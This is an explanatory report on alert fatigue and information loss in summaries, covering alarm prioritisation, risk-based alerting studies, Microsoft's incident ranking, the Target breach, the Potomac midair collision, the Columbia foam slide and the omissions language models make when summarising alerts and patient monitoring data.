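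A high-priority class is useful only if it is small. In the earlier case, 250 alarms arrive in ten minutes, one of them matters, and the operator has time for only ten of them. Suppose engineers have correctly rated the important alarm high, and the operator takes the high-priority alarms first but in no particular order.

| Share of alarms rated high | High-priority alarms | Chance of reaching the important one |
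|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 or 13 | 80% |
| 20% | 50 | 20% |
| 50% | 125 | 8% |
| 87% (Milford Haven) | About 218 | 5% |
| No priorities | – | 4% |

The table assumes that the alarms going off have the same mix of priorities as the whole system. During an upset, a larger share of them may be high priority.

Engineers have much the same incentive to rate alarms high as to add them. Rating one more alarm high makes that alarm easier for operators to reach and the other high-priority alarms slightly harder, so it makes sense for someone to control how many alarms are rated high.

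### Risk-based alerting

In security operations centres, whoever writes a detection rule usually gives it a fixed severity level, which also sets the priority of its alerts. But an alert's importance often depends on what else has happened. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be harmless, but if all three occur on one computer in one day, an intruder may be stealing data.

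Risk-based alerting, which practitioners proposed in 2018 and the software company Splunk popularised, scores alerts using this kind of context. In the usual version, an analyst gets an alert only when the risk score for a computer or user passes a threshold. Companies have reported large gains from it at Splunk's conferences, and one said its share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%. These are anecdotes from companies that were happy with the method, so they may not be typical.

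Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of risk-based alerting in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). They replaced the threshold with a ranking, so analysts could work down the list until they ran out of time. They drew three hypotheses from existing practice and added two more, about severity and irregular timing.

| Hypothesis | An alert scores higher if | Reasoning |
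|---|---|---|
| Severity | Its detection rule has a high severity level | The rule's author expected it to indicate something serious |
| Accumulation | Many alerts concern the same computer in a short time | Attacks often cause bursts of alerts |
| Variety | Several kinds of alert concern the same computer | A misconfiguration tends to repeat one kind, while an attack has several steps |
| Rarity | Alerts of its kind seldom occur | Harmless software does much the same thing every day |
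| Irregular timing | Alerts of its kind don't recur at regular intervals | Scheduled tasks run to a timetable |

Each hypothesis gives an alert a score between 0 and 1, and the final score is a weighted average of the five. The method needs no machine learning and very little computing power. One core of a desktop processor scored an average of 413 alerts a second.

To choose the weights fairly, the researchers found the best weights for each dataset, then ranked its alerts using the average of the best weights for the other seven. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because six of the eight datasets form three pairs, and in each pair two detection systems recorded the same simulated attack. The weights for each of these six therefore came partly from the other dataset in its pair.

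### What an AUROC of 0.92 means

Uetz and colleagues mainly measured AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The combined method averaged 0.92 across the eight datasets, while severity alone averaged 0.72.

With a score of 0.92, a true alert still has, on average, 8% of the false alerts ranked above it. If there are 15,000 false alerts, that is 1,200, which would take an analyst 20 hours to get through at a minute each. Ranking by severity alone, which scores 0.72, would leave 4,200 false alerts above it, or 70 hours of work.

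AUROC doesn't depend on how rare true alerts are, so it's easy to forget the base rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, 15,000 alerts would include one or two true ones.

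Two rankings with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many true alerts a team finds in limited time. With 100 true alerts and 15,000 false ones, one ranking might put 92 of the true alerts at the very top and the other eight at the very bottom. Another might put all 100 just below the first 1,200 false alerts. Both have an AUROC of 0.92, but a team with time to check only the top 100 alerts would find 92 true ones with the first ranking and none with the second.

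AUROC also doesn't account for loss. The score would be the same even if the eight true alerts at the bottom were the most dangerous. It favors sorting by probability, which put the payment server in position 21.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing a ranking at the number of alerts a team can review in a day, and comparing it with ranking by severity alone. Uetz and colleagues preferred to measure rankings by AUROC because that number varies between teams, but they also give two examples of a team that can review only the top 10% of alerts. In the dataset with the lowest share of true alerts, the Uetz method put 43 of the 44 true alerts in the top 10%, compared with about 29 for severity alone. In the dataset with the next lowest share, it put 50 of 51 there, compared with about eight for severity alone.

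These results are impressive, but an analyst would still be reviewing mostly false alarms. The top 10% of the first dataset is about 919 alerts, so fewer than 5% of those would be true.

### Results by dataset

The average of 0.92 covers datasets that differ greatly in length and in how many of their alerts were true. Sigma, Falco, Wazuh and Suricata produced the alerts.

| Dataset | Alerts | True | Duration | AUROC, severity alone | AUROC, combined |
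|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDALE, Sigma | 1,819 | 3% | 27 days | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| ERPCorp, Falco | 15,060 | 12% | 6 days | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AIT-ADS, Wazuh | 23,116 | 33% | 4 days | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AIT-ADS, Suricata | 9,186 | 0.5% | 4 days | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| SOCBED, Sigma | 172 | 21% | 95 minutes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SOCBED, Suricata | 170 | 81% | 85 minutes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| APT29S2, Sigma | 13,861 | 98% | 19 minutes | 0.74 | 0.84 |
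| APT29S2, Suricata | 453 | 31% | 11 minutes | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The combined method did best on the four longest recordings, where it averaged 0.99. Its weakest results came from recordings of under 20 minutes. In one of these, 98% of the alerts were true, which is unlike any real operations centre, so the overall average may understate how well the method ranked the more realistic data. Ranking by severity alone was slightly better than the combined method on one dataset and clearly better on another, but it was close to chance on three.

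Of the five hypotheses, variety was the best on its own, averaging 0.87 when the software counted the different kinds of alert within an hour. Accumulation reached 0.81 over one minute. Rarity and irregular timing did not significantly beat chance. With a one-day window, rarity scored 0.99 on the Suricata alerts from AIT-ADS but 0.07 on the Wazuh alerts from the same attack, where it ranked nearly all the true alerts below the false ones. The attack caused a third of the Wazuh alerts, so the true alerts were probably too common to look unusual.

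On average, the best weights were 44% for variety, 24% for accumulation, 12% for severity and 10% each for rarity and irregular timing. These weights favour alerts that come in groups. A severe, rare and irregular alert that occurs alone on a quiet computer would score 0.32 if it got full marks for those three qualities and nothing for accumulation or variety. A mild, routine alert in the middle of a varied burst could score 0.68.

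This makes sense for cyberattacks because a single step often triggers several detection rules, but it would be a poor way to find a serious fault that produces only one alert. Uetz and colleagues also point out that attackers who know about the method could spread their steps over a longer period than the software examines.

The software got its best results by looking at alerts both before and after the one it was scoring, so with a one-hour window it has to wait half an hour for a final score. When it used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. Uetz and colleagues consider this drop manageable for teams that need a ranking immediately, but 0.75 is barely better than the 0.72 for severity alone.

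The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Only the ERPCorp dataset contains normal activity from a real company, and even there the attack was simulated. The attacks mostly imitate patient, skilled intruders, and all the detection systems are open source. The researchers did not test whether analysts would trust the ranking or feel less fatigued.

They also assumed that every alert takes equally long to review, because they knew of no accepted way to estimate the time. Under the expected-loss rule, handling time matters as much as probability, so a method that ignores it could fill a shift with a few slow investigations. They left out each computer's importance because such ratings are subjective. Their ranking is therefore mostly an estimate of which alerts are true, and it uses severity as a rough substitute for loss.

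### Adaptive incident prioritisation

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to ranking by importance. The system orders the incident lists in Microsoft Defender, a security product, for tens of thousands of organisations. It is meant to put the most urgent incidents first, even when less urgent ones are also real.

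The method adapts BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. A search engine gives more weight to a rare word than to a common one. Microsoft's software treats an incident as a collection of components, such as a severity level, a detector, an attack technique or the involvement of a critical computer, and gives each component a weight for rarity:

rarity = log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

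*N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days, and *n* is the number that contain the component. Among a million incidents, a component that occurs in 1,000 gets about ten times the weight of one that occurs in half of them.

Each repeat of a component adds less weight than the one before. In an incident of average size, a component that occurs *f* times has its weight multiplied by 3*f* / (*f* + 2). The multiplier is 1 for a single occurrence, 2.5 for ten, and never more than 3, so a noisy detector can't push an incident to the top just by firing repeatedly.

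A rare component is not always urgent, so security researchers adjust the weights by hand, multiplying them by factors from 0.1 to 2, mostly to reduce the weight of components they consider unimportant. The software then adds up the adjusted weights to get the incident's score and shows analysts which components contributed most.

The system learns by recounting the components every day across many customers. It ignores a new component until a daily count includes it. This stops meaningless new labels from jumping to the top of the list, but it also means that a new danger sign adds nothing to an incident's score when it first appears, though the incident's other components still count.

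To test the ranking, experts reviewed the full incident lists of 1,000 organisations and picked the incidents that analysts should look at first. They did not see the software's scores. The table shows what share of the experts' top ten also appeared in each method's top ten.

| Ranking method | Share of the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 9.5% |
| Time | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
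| Highest severity | 52.1% |
| Standard BM25 | 78.6% |
| BM25 with the experts' adjustments | 90.3% |
| Full system | 92.8% |

The standard formula accounted for much of the improvement over ranking by severity, and the manual adjustments accounted for most of the rest. Security researchers both made those adjustments and judged the results, so part of the agreement may reflect their shared opinions. The test measured agreement with experts, not harm prevented. On average the system left out less than one of the experts' top ten incidents, but this doesn't show how serious the missing incidents were.

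After the launch, Freitas and colleagues used records from 473,000 daily incident lists to compare the software's top ten incidents with the top ten by severity. Analysts opened the details of incidents in the software's top ten 5.8% more often. The two top tens were about 80% the same, and where they differed, analysts opened the incidents from the software's top ten 56% more often.

This is weaker evidence than the expert review, because people tend to click on whatever is near the top, and analysts saw the software's order by default and kept it in 97.4% of sessions. Freitas and colleagues say that these figures do not show an effect on productivity. In a survey of 17 customers, ten said the scores reflected priority, six said they partly did, and one said they did not.

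### Learning from what analysts dismissed

A ranking can be trained on records of analysts' past decisions, so that it promotes alerts like those they investigated and demotes alerts like those they dismissed. Freitas and colleagues avoided relying directly on these records because they can be sparse or biased.

The bias can hide a real danger. Suppose one kind of alert occurs 200 times a year and is real twice. Analysts are used to finding nothing, so they close all 200 after a quick look. A model trained on those 200 dismissals will estimate the probability that such an alert is real at about zero. The ranking multiplies this probability by the loss, so these alerts go to the bottom of the list even if the loss would be very large. After that nobody opens them, so the records never gain a real case that could correct the model.

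Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too much on their tools' severity scores, which creates blind spots that attackers can exploit. A model trained on those analysts' decisions would reproduce the blind spots. Even careful people produce misleading records when real cases are rare. The radiologists who missed 30% of the added cancers would have recorded those patients as healthy.

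Microsoft's system has an optional feature that lets an organisation's analysts vote a component up or down in importance, though the company has not switched it on. Six negative votes in a row would halve the component's weight, and more would have no further effect. A component that started with ten times the weight of a common one would still have five times its weight after those votes, so habitual dismissal could lower an incident's ranking but not hide it completely.

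The security researchers' own adjustments have a looser limit. They can cut a weight to a tenth, which would make that same rare component count no more than the common one. If they are wrong about what is noise, the mistake affects every customer.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal data of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. The company's software had raised alerts about the intruders, and its staff had seen at least some of these alerts.

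Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that draws on press coverage and expert analyses, gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Intruders enter the network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour |
| 30 November | Intruders install malware for sending out stolen data; detection software from FireEye raises alerts |
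| 2 December | Intruders update the malware and start sending data out; FireEye's software raises more alerts |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department notifies Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, described how the company compressed alerts in testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). Its systems logged an average of more than a billion activities a day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security operations centre, whose staff opened dozens of cases daily for further assessment. Some of the intruders' activity reached the staff, who evaluated it.

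Evidence of an attack therefore remained after a reduction of more than a million to one. According to *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014), a security team in Bangalore received alerts on 30 November and flagged them to the team in Minneapolis. The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach* quotes a spokesperson saying that the team had evaluated and acted on the activity but decided that "it did not warrant immediate follow up".

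The team's reasons for that decision are not on the public record. The sources offer alert fatigue only as a possible explanation, though people often cite Target as a case of it. The Senate staff wrote that employees could have taken the alert for a false alarm if the system went off often. Forrester's *Target Breach*, an industry analyst's commentary, suggests that the alerts could have been lost among many others and asks how many the team was getting. If Mulligan's few hundred events a day were 300, that would be about two every ten minutes. This is not a flood by control-room standards, but a security event can take much longer to investigate than a process alarm.

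The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", would have made it harder to rank because it gave no hint of what the malware could do or how much Target could lose. Forrester also quotes a press report that the later alerts all had the highest urgency on FireEye's scale. That rating's usefulness depends on how many other alerts had it, and nobody has published the figure. Target had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically, so the response depended on the staff's judgement.

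A British case has a better-documented cause. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) that a high-priority alert went off within ten minutes of a breach at Capita, an outsourcing company. Capita took 58 hours to respond appropriately, against a target of one hour. The alert had the right priority, but the security operations centre was understaffed.

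## Averages and health scores that hide a single severe fault

Many displays combine hundreds of readings into one number or colour, which can hide a single severe fault even though no filter has removed it. A ranked list, by contrast, keeps every alert as a separate line, even if nobody reads to the bottom.

### One failing pump among 500

Suppose a company runs 500 similar pumps and rates each on a severity scale from 0 (no problem) to 100 (about to fail). All 500 are rated 2, and then one jumps to 100. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,098, so the mean rises from 2.0 to 2.196, which a display would show as 2.2 or 2.

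A harmless change can produce the same mean. If 98 pumps go from 2 to 3 on a hot afternoon, the total is also 1,098.

| Measure | All pumps at 2 | One pump at 100 | 98 pumps at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Health score (100 minus the mean) | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99th percentile | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of pumps above 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest reading | 2 | 100 | 3 |

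The 99th percentile, the level that 99% of pumps do not exceed, does worst here. It rises on the hot afternoon but not when a pump is failing, because the top 1% of readings don't affect it. It would stay at 2 even if three more pumps reached 100.

Counting the pumps above a limit shows that a pump is faulty, but not whether it reads 51 or 100. If the display gives a percentage instead of a count, one pump in 500 is 0.2%, which rounds to zero. The highest reading shows how bad the worst pump is, but it can't rise further when a second pump fails. If the first pump has to wait a week for a spare part, the highest reading won't help operators find other faults that week.

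A single fault moves the mean less as the group grows. If one pump reads 100 and the rest read 2, the mean is 11.8 for ten pumps but only 2.02 for 5,000. Averaging over time has the same effect. If a pump that normally reads 2 reads 100 for one minute, its hourly mean rises to 3.6 and its daily mean to 2.07.

Showing the mean as a colour hides even more. If the display turns amber when the mean reaches 10, the colour won't change until 41 pumps are at 100. If the failing pump stops sending data and the software leaves it out of the calculation, the mean returns to 2.0, just as it would if someone had repaired the pump.

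### Weighted health scores

A composite health score combines different kinds of reading, usually as a weighted average. Suppose a pump's score is 30% temperature, 30% vibration, 20% flow, 15% power use and 5% seal leakage, each rated from 0 (failed) to 100 (perfect), and the display is green at 80 or above. If the seal fails completely, the score drops from 100 to 95. If the power-use rating also falls to 0, the score is 80 and the display is still green.

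A component can never lower the score by more than its own weight. To turn this display amber by itself, a component needs a weight of more than 20%. The weights add up to 100%, so at most four components can have that much. In a score with ten components, at least six will therefore be weighted too low for a fault in any one of them to turn the display amber, however the weights are adjusted.

Showing the worst component next to the score is simpler than multiplying the components instead of adding them. Multiplying makes the whole score zero when any component is zero, but it also lets one broken sensor that reports zero turn a healthy pump red.

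### What an alarm on the worst unit costs

One remedy for the 500 pumps is to sound an alarm when the highest reading passes a limit, but among many healthy readings, the highest is usually quite high by chance.

Suppose healthy readings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5. A single healthy pump reads more than three standard deviations above the mean, or 3.5, in about one check out of 740. But the highest of 500 independent readings is on average about three standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one of them passes 3.5 is:

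1 − (1 − 0.00135)^500 ≈ 49%

With one check a minute, that is almost five false alarms every ten minutes, well above the one or two that EEMUA considers manageable in normal operation. A higher limit fixes this but misses more moderate faults. The last column of the table shows how often a single check would catch a fault that raises a pump's average reading from 2 to 4.

| Alarm limit | False alarms per check, one pump | False alarms per check, highest of 500 | Moderate fault caught |
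|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.3% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 3.5 | 0.13% | 49% | 84% |
| 4.0 | 0.003% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 0.00003% | 0.014% | 16% |

All four limits would catch the pump at 100, so raising the limit doesn't make the most severe faults harder to detect. A moderate fault that lasts can also be caught at a later check. With a limit of 4.0 and independent readings, the chance that five checks in a row would all miss it is only 3%. But real readings often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so a limit may give more false alarms than the table shows.

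The mean can still reveal the fault if the pumps vary independently. The mean of 500 readings then has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so a jump of 0.2 would stand out on a detailed chart. But pumps tend to vary together, with the weather or the workload, and then a jump of that size looks like normal variation. Showing the mean, the highest reading and the name of the worst pump takes up little more space than the mean alone and works in both cases.

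### Why later stages can't restore what is lost

If a summary *f* gives the same result for two situations A and B, then anything calculated from that result alone, *g*, must also be the same for both:

if *f*(A) = *f*(B), then *g*(*f*(A)) = *g*(*f*(B))

The failing pump and the hot afternoon both have a mean of 2.196, so a program that receives only the mean can't distinguish them.

The general version of this is the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let X be the true condition of the plant, Y a summary of the readings, and Z anything produced from Y alone. Then:

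I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the failing pump and the hot afternoon are equally likely, the 500 readings contain one bit about which one happened. The mean contains zero bits, and so does every colour, ranking or written summary based on the mean.

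Later processing can still be useful despite the inequality. A chart of 500 readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but a person can use it much faster. The limit also doesn't apply to an operator who can open the individual readings, since they no longer depend on the summary.

A sufficient statistic for X is a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about X. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question. If all 500 pumps share one underlying level and vary around it as described above, the mean is sufficient for estimating that level but not for finding out whether one pump has failed.

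For that question, suppose that either every pump is healthy or exactly one, equally likely to be any of them, has risen by a known amount *d*. With readings *x* and standard deviation *σ*, a sufficient statistic is the sum of this quantity over all the pumps:

exp(*d* × *x* / *σ*²)

With *d* = 2 and *σ* = 0.5, a pump that reads one point higher than another counts about 3,000 times as much. The highest few readings therefore determine the result, so the worst case is a good rough measure for a single fault. A technician also needs to know which pump is faulty, and even this sum doesn't identify it.

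Some decisions need much less information. If the rule is to send a technician to the site whenever any pump passes 50, a yes or no is enough. A summary is safe if it keeps everything the decision depends on, so engineers have to define the decision before they choose the summary.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

The best summary also depends on the penalty for each error. Suppose the software has to describe all 500 pumps with one severity figure. The mean is best if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median is best if the penalty is the size of the error.

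Now suppose that understating a pump's severity by one point costs *k* times as much as overstating it by one point. For a reported figure *a* between 2 and 100, the total cost is:

499 × (*a* − 2) + *k* × (100 − *a*)

Raising *a* by one point adds 499 to the penalty for the healthy pumps and subtracts *k* from the penalty for the failing one, so reporting 100 is best only if *k* is greater than 499. Someone who considers understatement 100 times as bad as overstatement (*k* = 100) would still do best to report 2.

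Converting each reading into expected harm before averaging works better. The failing pump raises the average harm from 4 to 24 if harm grows with the square of severity, and from 8 to about 2,008 if it grows with the cube. Like ranking alerts by expected loss, this method depends heavily on estimates for rare, severe cases.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The jet was about to land on runway 33. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the helicopter route's maximum height of 200 feet had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a plane approaching that runway.

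The NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists many earlier encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar, commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically |
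| Radar, two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, of which 348 were within 500 feet |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls in 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls in 172,518 reports |

The first row amounts to about 390 encounters a month and the second to about two, so the choice of limit changes the count by a factor of 180. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably ordinary traffic in a crowded area, and the radar data don't show whether the pilots had each other in sight.

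Even so, counts like these give some indication of the collision risk. On the two helicopter routes, there were almost 12 times as many encounters within 1,000 feet as within 500 feet. If the number fell by the same factor with each further halving of the distance, there would have been about 30 encounters within 250 feet, two or three within 125 feet and 0.2 within 62 feet, which is roughly the size of the aircraft. That suggests about a one-in-five chance of a collision during the period. The extrapolation is crude, partly because pilots may be more likely to see and avoid each other at close range, but the estimated risk is far too high for airline passengers.

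The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had access to most of these data. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to a data-sharing programme but could not see the radar data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in the programme, did not collect safety data from its helicopters, and had no near-miss reports from the area.

FAA software scored encounters between aircraft by their distance apart, projected closest distance and closing speed, and sent the riskiest to reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 encounters around the airport, and the reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether people had followed the rules. Pilots were allowed to keep their distance by sight, so aircraft could come very close without anyone breaking a rule.

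The NTSB faults the FAA for not routinely combining its records of close encounters to see where they were concentrated. It does not blame averaging. In 2022 the FAA introduced a review process that included such analysis, but stopped using it after three months in order to revise it. The data survived, and a map made from the radar records shows a cluster of encounters at the accident site. Anyone with access to the records could have gone back to them, whereas in the pump example the mean permanently erased the difference.

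One overall rate made the airport look safer than it was. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is likely. Near the airport, it gave 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But to avoid nuisance alerts, the system withholds these instructions below 900 feet during descent, so the rate left out conflicts close to the runway. The NTSB does not say that this rate reassured anyone. The same rule applied on the night of the accident, when the jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision but received no instruction to climb or descend.

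Records of helicopter altitude give different impressions depending on whether you count positions or flights. On the part of the route where the accident happened, 17% of recorded positions were above the height limit, but 49% of flights went above it at least once.

Better statistics might not have been enough, because some people already knew about the danger. After a near miss in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for ground movements.

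The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the placement of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and available data or to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's high workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the organisations as a contributing factor.

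The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, largely accepted the criticism about data. He told a Senate subcommittee that the problem was "a failure to translate that data into action", according to AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026). Ryan's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a National Academies committee also found that the FAA had not consistently used available safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes worked.

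The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them. The FAA has said it is creating new ways to share data on near mid-air collisions, The Air Current reports. Depending on the definition, such a database could have shown about 390 encounters a month at this airport in the years before the accident, or about two.

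## Language models that summarise or dismiss alerts

A written summary can hide a severe fault as completely as an average can, and it can also contain a false statement. People wrote such summaries long before language models did, and one such summary helped to obscure the danger to the space shuttle *Columbia*.

### The slide about *Columbia*'s foam

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their findings on slides. Managers concluded that the foam was no threat to the flight. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

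One slide compared the strike with tests in which foam had hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds as if the tiles were probably safer than predicted. In fact, "conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage. The most important fact came at the very bottom. The piece of foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, and the test pieces had a volume of 3. By those figures the foam was 640 times too large for the tests to reveal much about it. (Later analysis put the ratio at 400.)

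The board that investigated the accident criticised both the layout and the wording. The slide spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times. According to Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, their meanings ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

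Staff then shortened the message again, cutting the engineers' 40-minute briefing to three minutes for the managers who ran the mission. Emails from worried engineers never reached those managers.

A better slide might not have saved the crew. Managers had already turned down a request for pictures of the wing, and the slide was about tiles, while the foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge. But a careful reader could at least find the crucial number on the slide, which wouldn't be possible with a summary that left it out.

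### What a language model does with alerts

Alert-handling software built on a language model usually receives a set of alerts with logs and other records. It selects what seems relevant and writes a short summary, often with a likely cause. Some systems also recommend whether to close the case. The summarising stage of AlertGuardian, the cloud-alert system described earlier, works roughly this way.

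Long records may go through several rounds of compression. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for investigating cyberattacks that splits very long logs into segments. The model summarises the first segment, then updates that summary as it reads each of the others. If it drops a detail from the first segment, it can't go back when something in the fourth shows that the detail mattered.

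Summarising can still help the model, much as a shorter list helps an operator. GPT-5 answered 88% of questions about network traffic correctly with the summarising step and 82% without it. On questions about malware, where there was less to read, GPT-5 did slightly better without the step.

A summary can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a model summarises the earlier invented case, in which a power failure set off 40 alarms at a chemical plant while a detector reported flammable gas.

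| Error | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Omission: an important fact is missing | "A power failure set off 41 alarms." |
| False reassurance: a dangerous condition appears as normal | "A power failure set off 41 alarms. Gas levels are normal." |
| Invention: a statement has no basis in the records | "A power failure set off 41 alarms. An electrician has restored power." |

A reader who doubts what the summary says about the gas levels or the electrician can check it against the records. An omission leaves no statement to check, so to find one the reader has to go through the original alarms and decide which of them belonged in the summary. That is the work the summary was supposed to save. The summary also reads just as smoothly when something is missing, so the reader can't tell from the writing that there is a reason to look.

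Omissions also seem to be common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians who reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts flagged 46 omissions and only five inventions. But the balance varies, and in another evaluation the paper cites, 47% of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had inventions.

### Summaries of patients' monitoring data

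In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention abnormal readings when summarising data from sensors and medical devices in the homes of people with dementia. The models wrote summaries for 100 patient-days (one patient on one day).

The researchers applied simple rules to the data to decide what the summaries should contain. A reading was abnormal if it fell outside a fixed range, such as 90 to 140 for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers). An abnormality was sustained if it lasted at least 30 minutes. A summary got credit only if it named the measurement and described it as abnormal.

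The models received the data as raw readings, as statistics with flags for abnormal values, or as charts with the limits marked. The table shows some of the results. The consistency score is SummaC, a standard measure of how well the source supports a summary. Another language model rated clarity.

| Data given as | Model | Abnormalities mentioned | Sustained abnormalities mentioned | Consistency score | Clarity (1 to 5) |
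|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Raw readings | Gemma-3-27B | 2% | 0% | 0.55 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33% | 40% | 0.64 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 60% | 0.55 | 1.79 |
| Charts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 100% | 0.38 | 2.71 |

Even with flags for abnormal values in front of them, the models that received statistics left out at least 63% of the abnormalities.

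Charts gave the best results, but the comparison favours them. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from charts, and it is far more capable than the other models. Its instructions also required set phrases such as "Abnormally High", which fitted the scoring rule, while the instructions for raw readings gave no normal ranges. A model that wrote "systolic pressure reached 177" without calling it high would have got no credit. The perfect score for sustained abnormalities may rest on as few as five cases, since every score on that measure was a multiple of 20%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

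The individual errors are more worrying than the averages. For one patient with a systolic pressure of 177, the model wrote that "Blood pressure remained within normal limits". This may be worse than omitting blood pressure, because a nurse who reads that it was normal has little reason to check the chart.

Another patient's pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55, but the model reported a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30. The scoring rule would count this as a success because the model described the pressure as abnormally high, so even the 46% figure may overstate the model's accuracy.

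Ordinary software can apply these rules without error, so checking whether 177 is more than 140 doesn't require a language model. It would be safer for the software to list every abnormal reading beside the summary, and for the model only to describe the day as a whole.

### Why similarity scores miss these errors

Many tests score a summary by counting the words it shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "Blood pressure was high in the afternoon and heart rate was normal." If a model writes "normal" instead of "high", 11 of the 12 words still match, so the summary scores 92% even though it reports high blood pressure as normal.

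Consistency scores such as SummaC use a trained model to judge whether the source supports what the summary states. They can catch false statements but don't penalise omissions. In the table, Llama-3-8B got a higher consistency score when it mentioned no abnormalities than Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it mentioned 46% of them. Llama's clarity rating was 4.00 whether it reported a third of the abnormalities or none.

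### Learning what clinicians used to include

To detect omissions, software needs a measure of what is important. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues built, learns one from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use. For 5,000 hospital admissions, the researchers used a language model to check whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence of the notes. They then trained a smaller model to predict, from the notes alone, which sentences a clinician would have used.

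After a language model summarises the notes for a new admission, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the notes by predicted importance. A language model then checks whether the summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the clinician sees the ones it leaves out. The process took under 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. Having a language model judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

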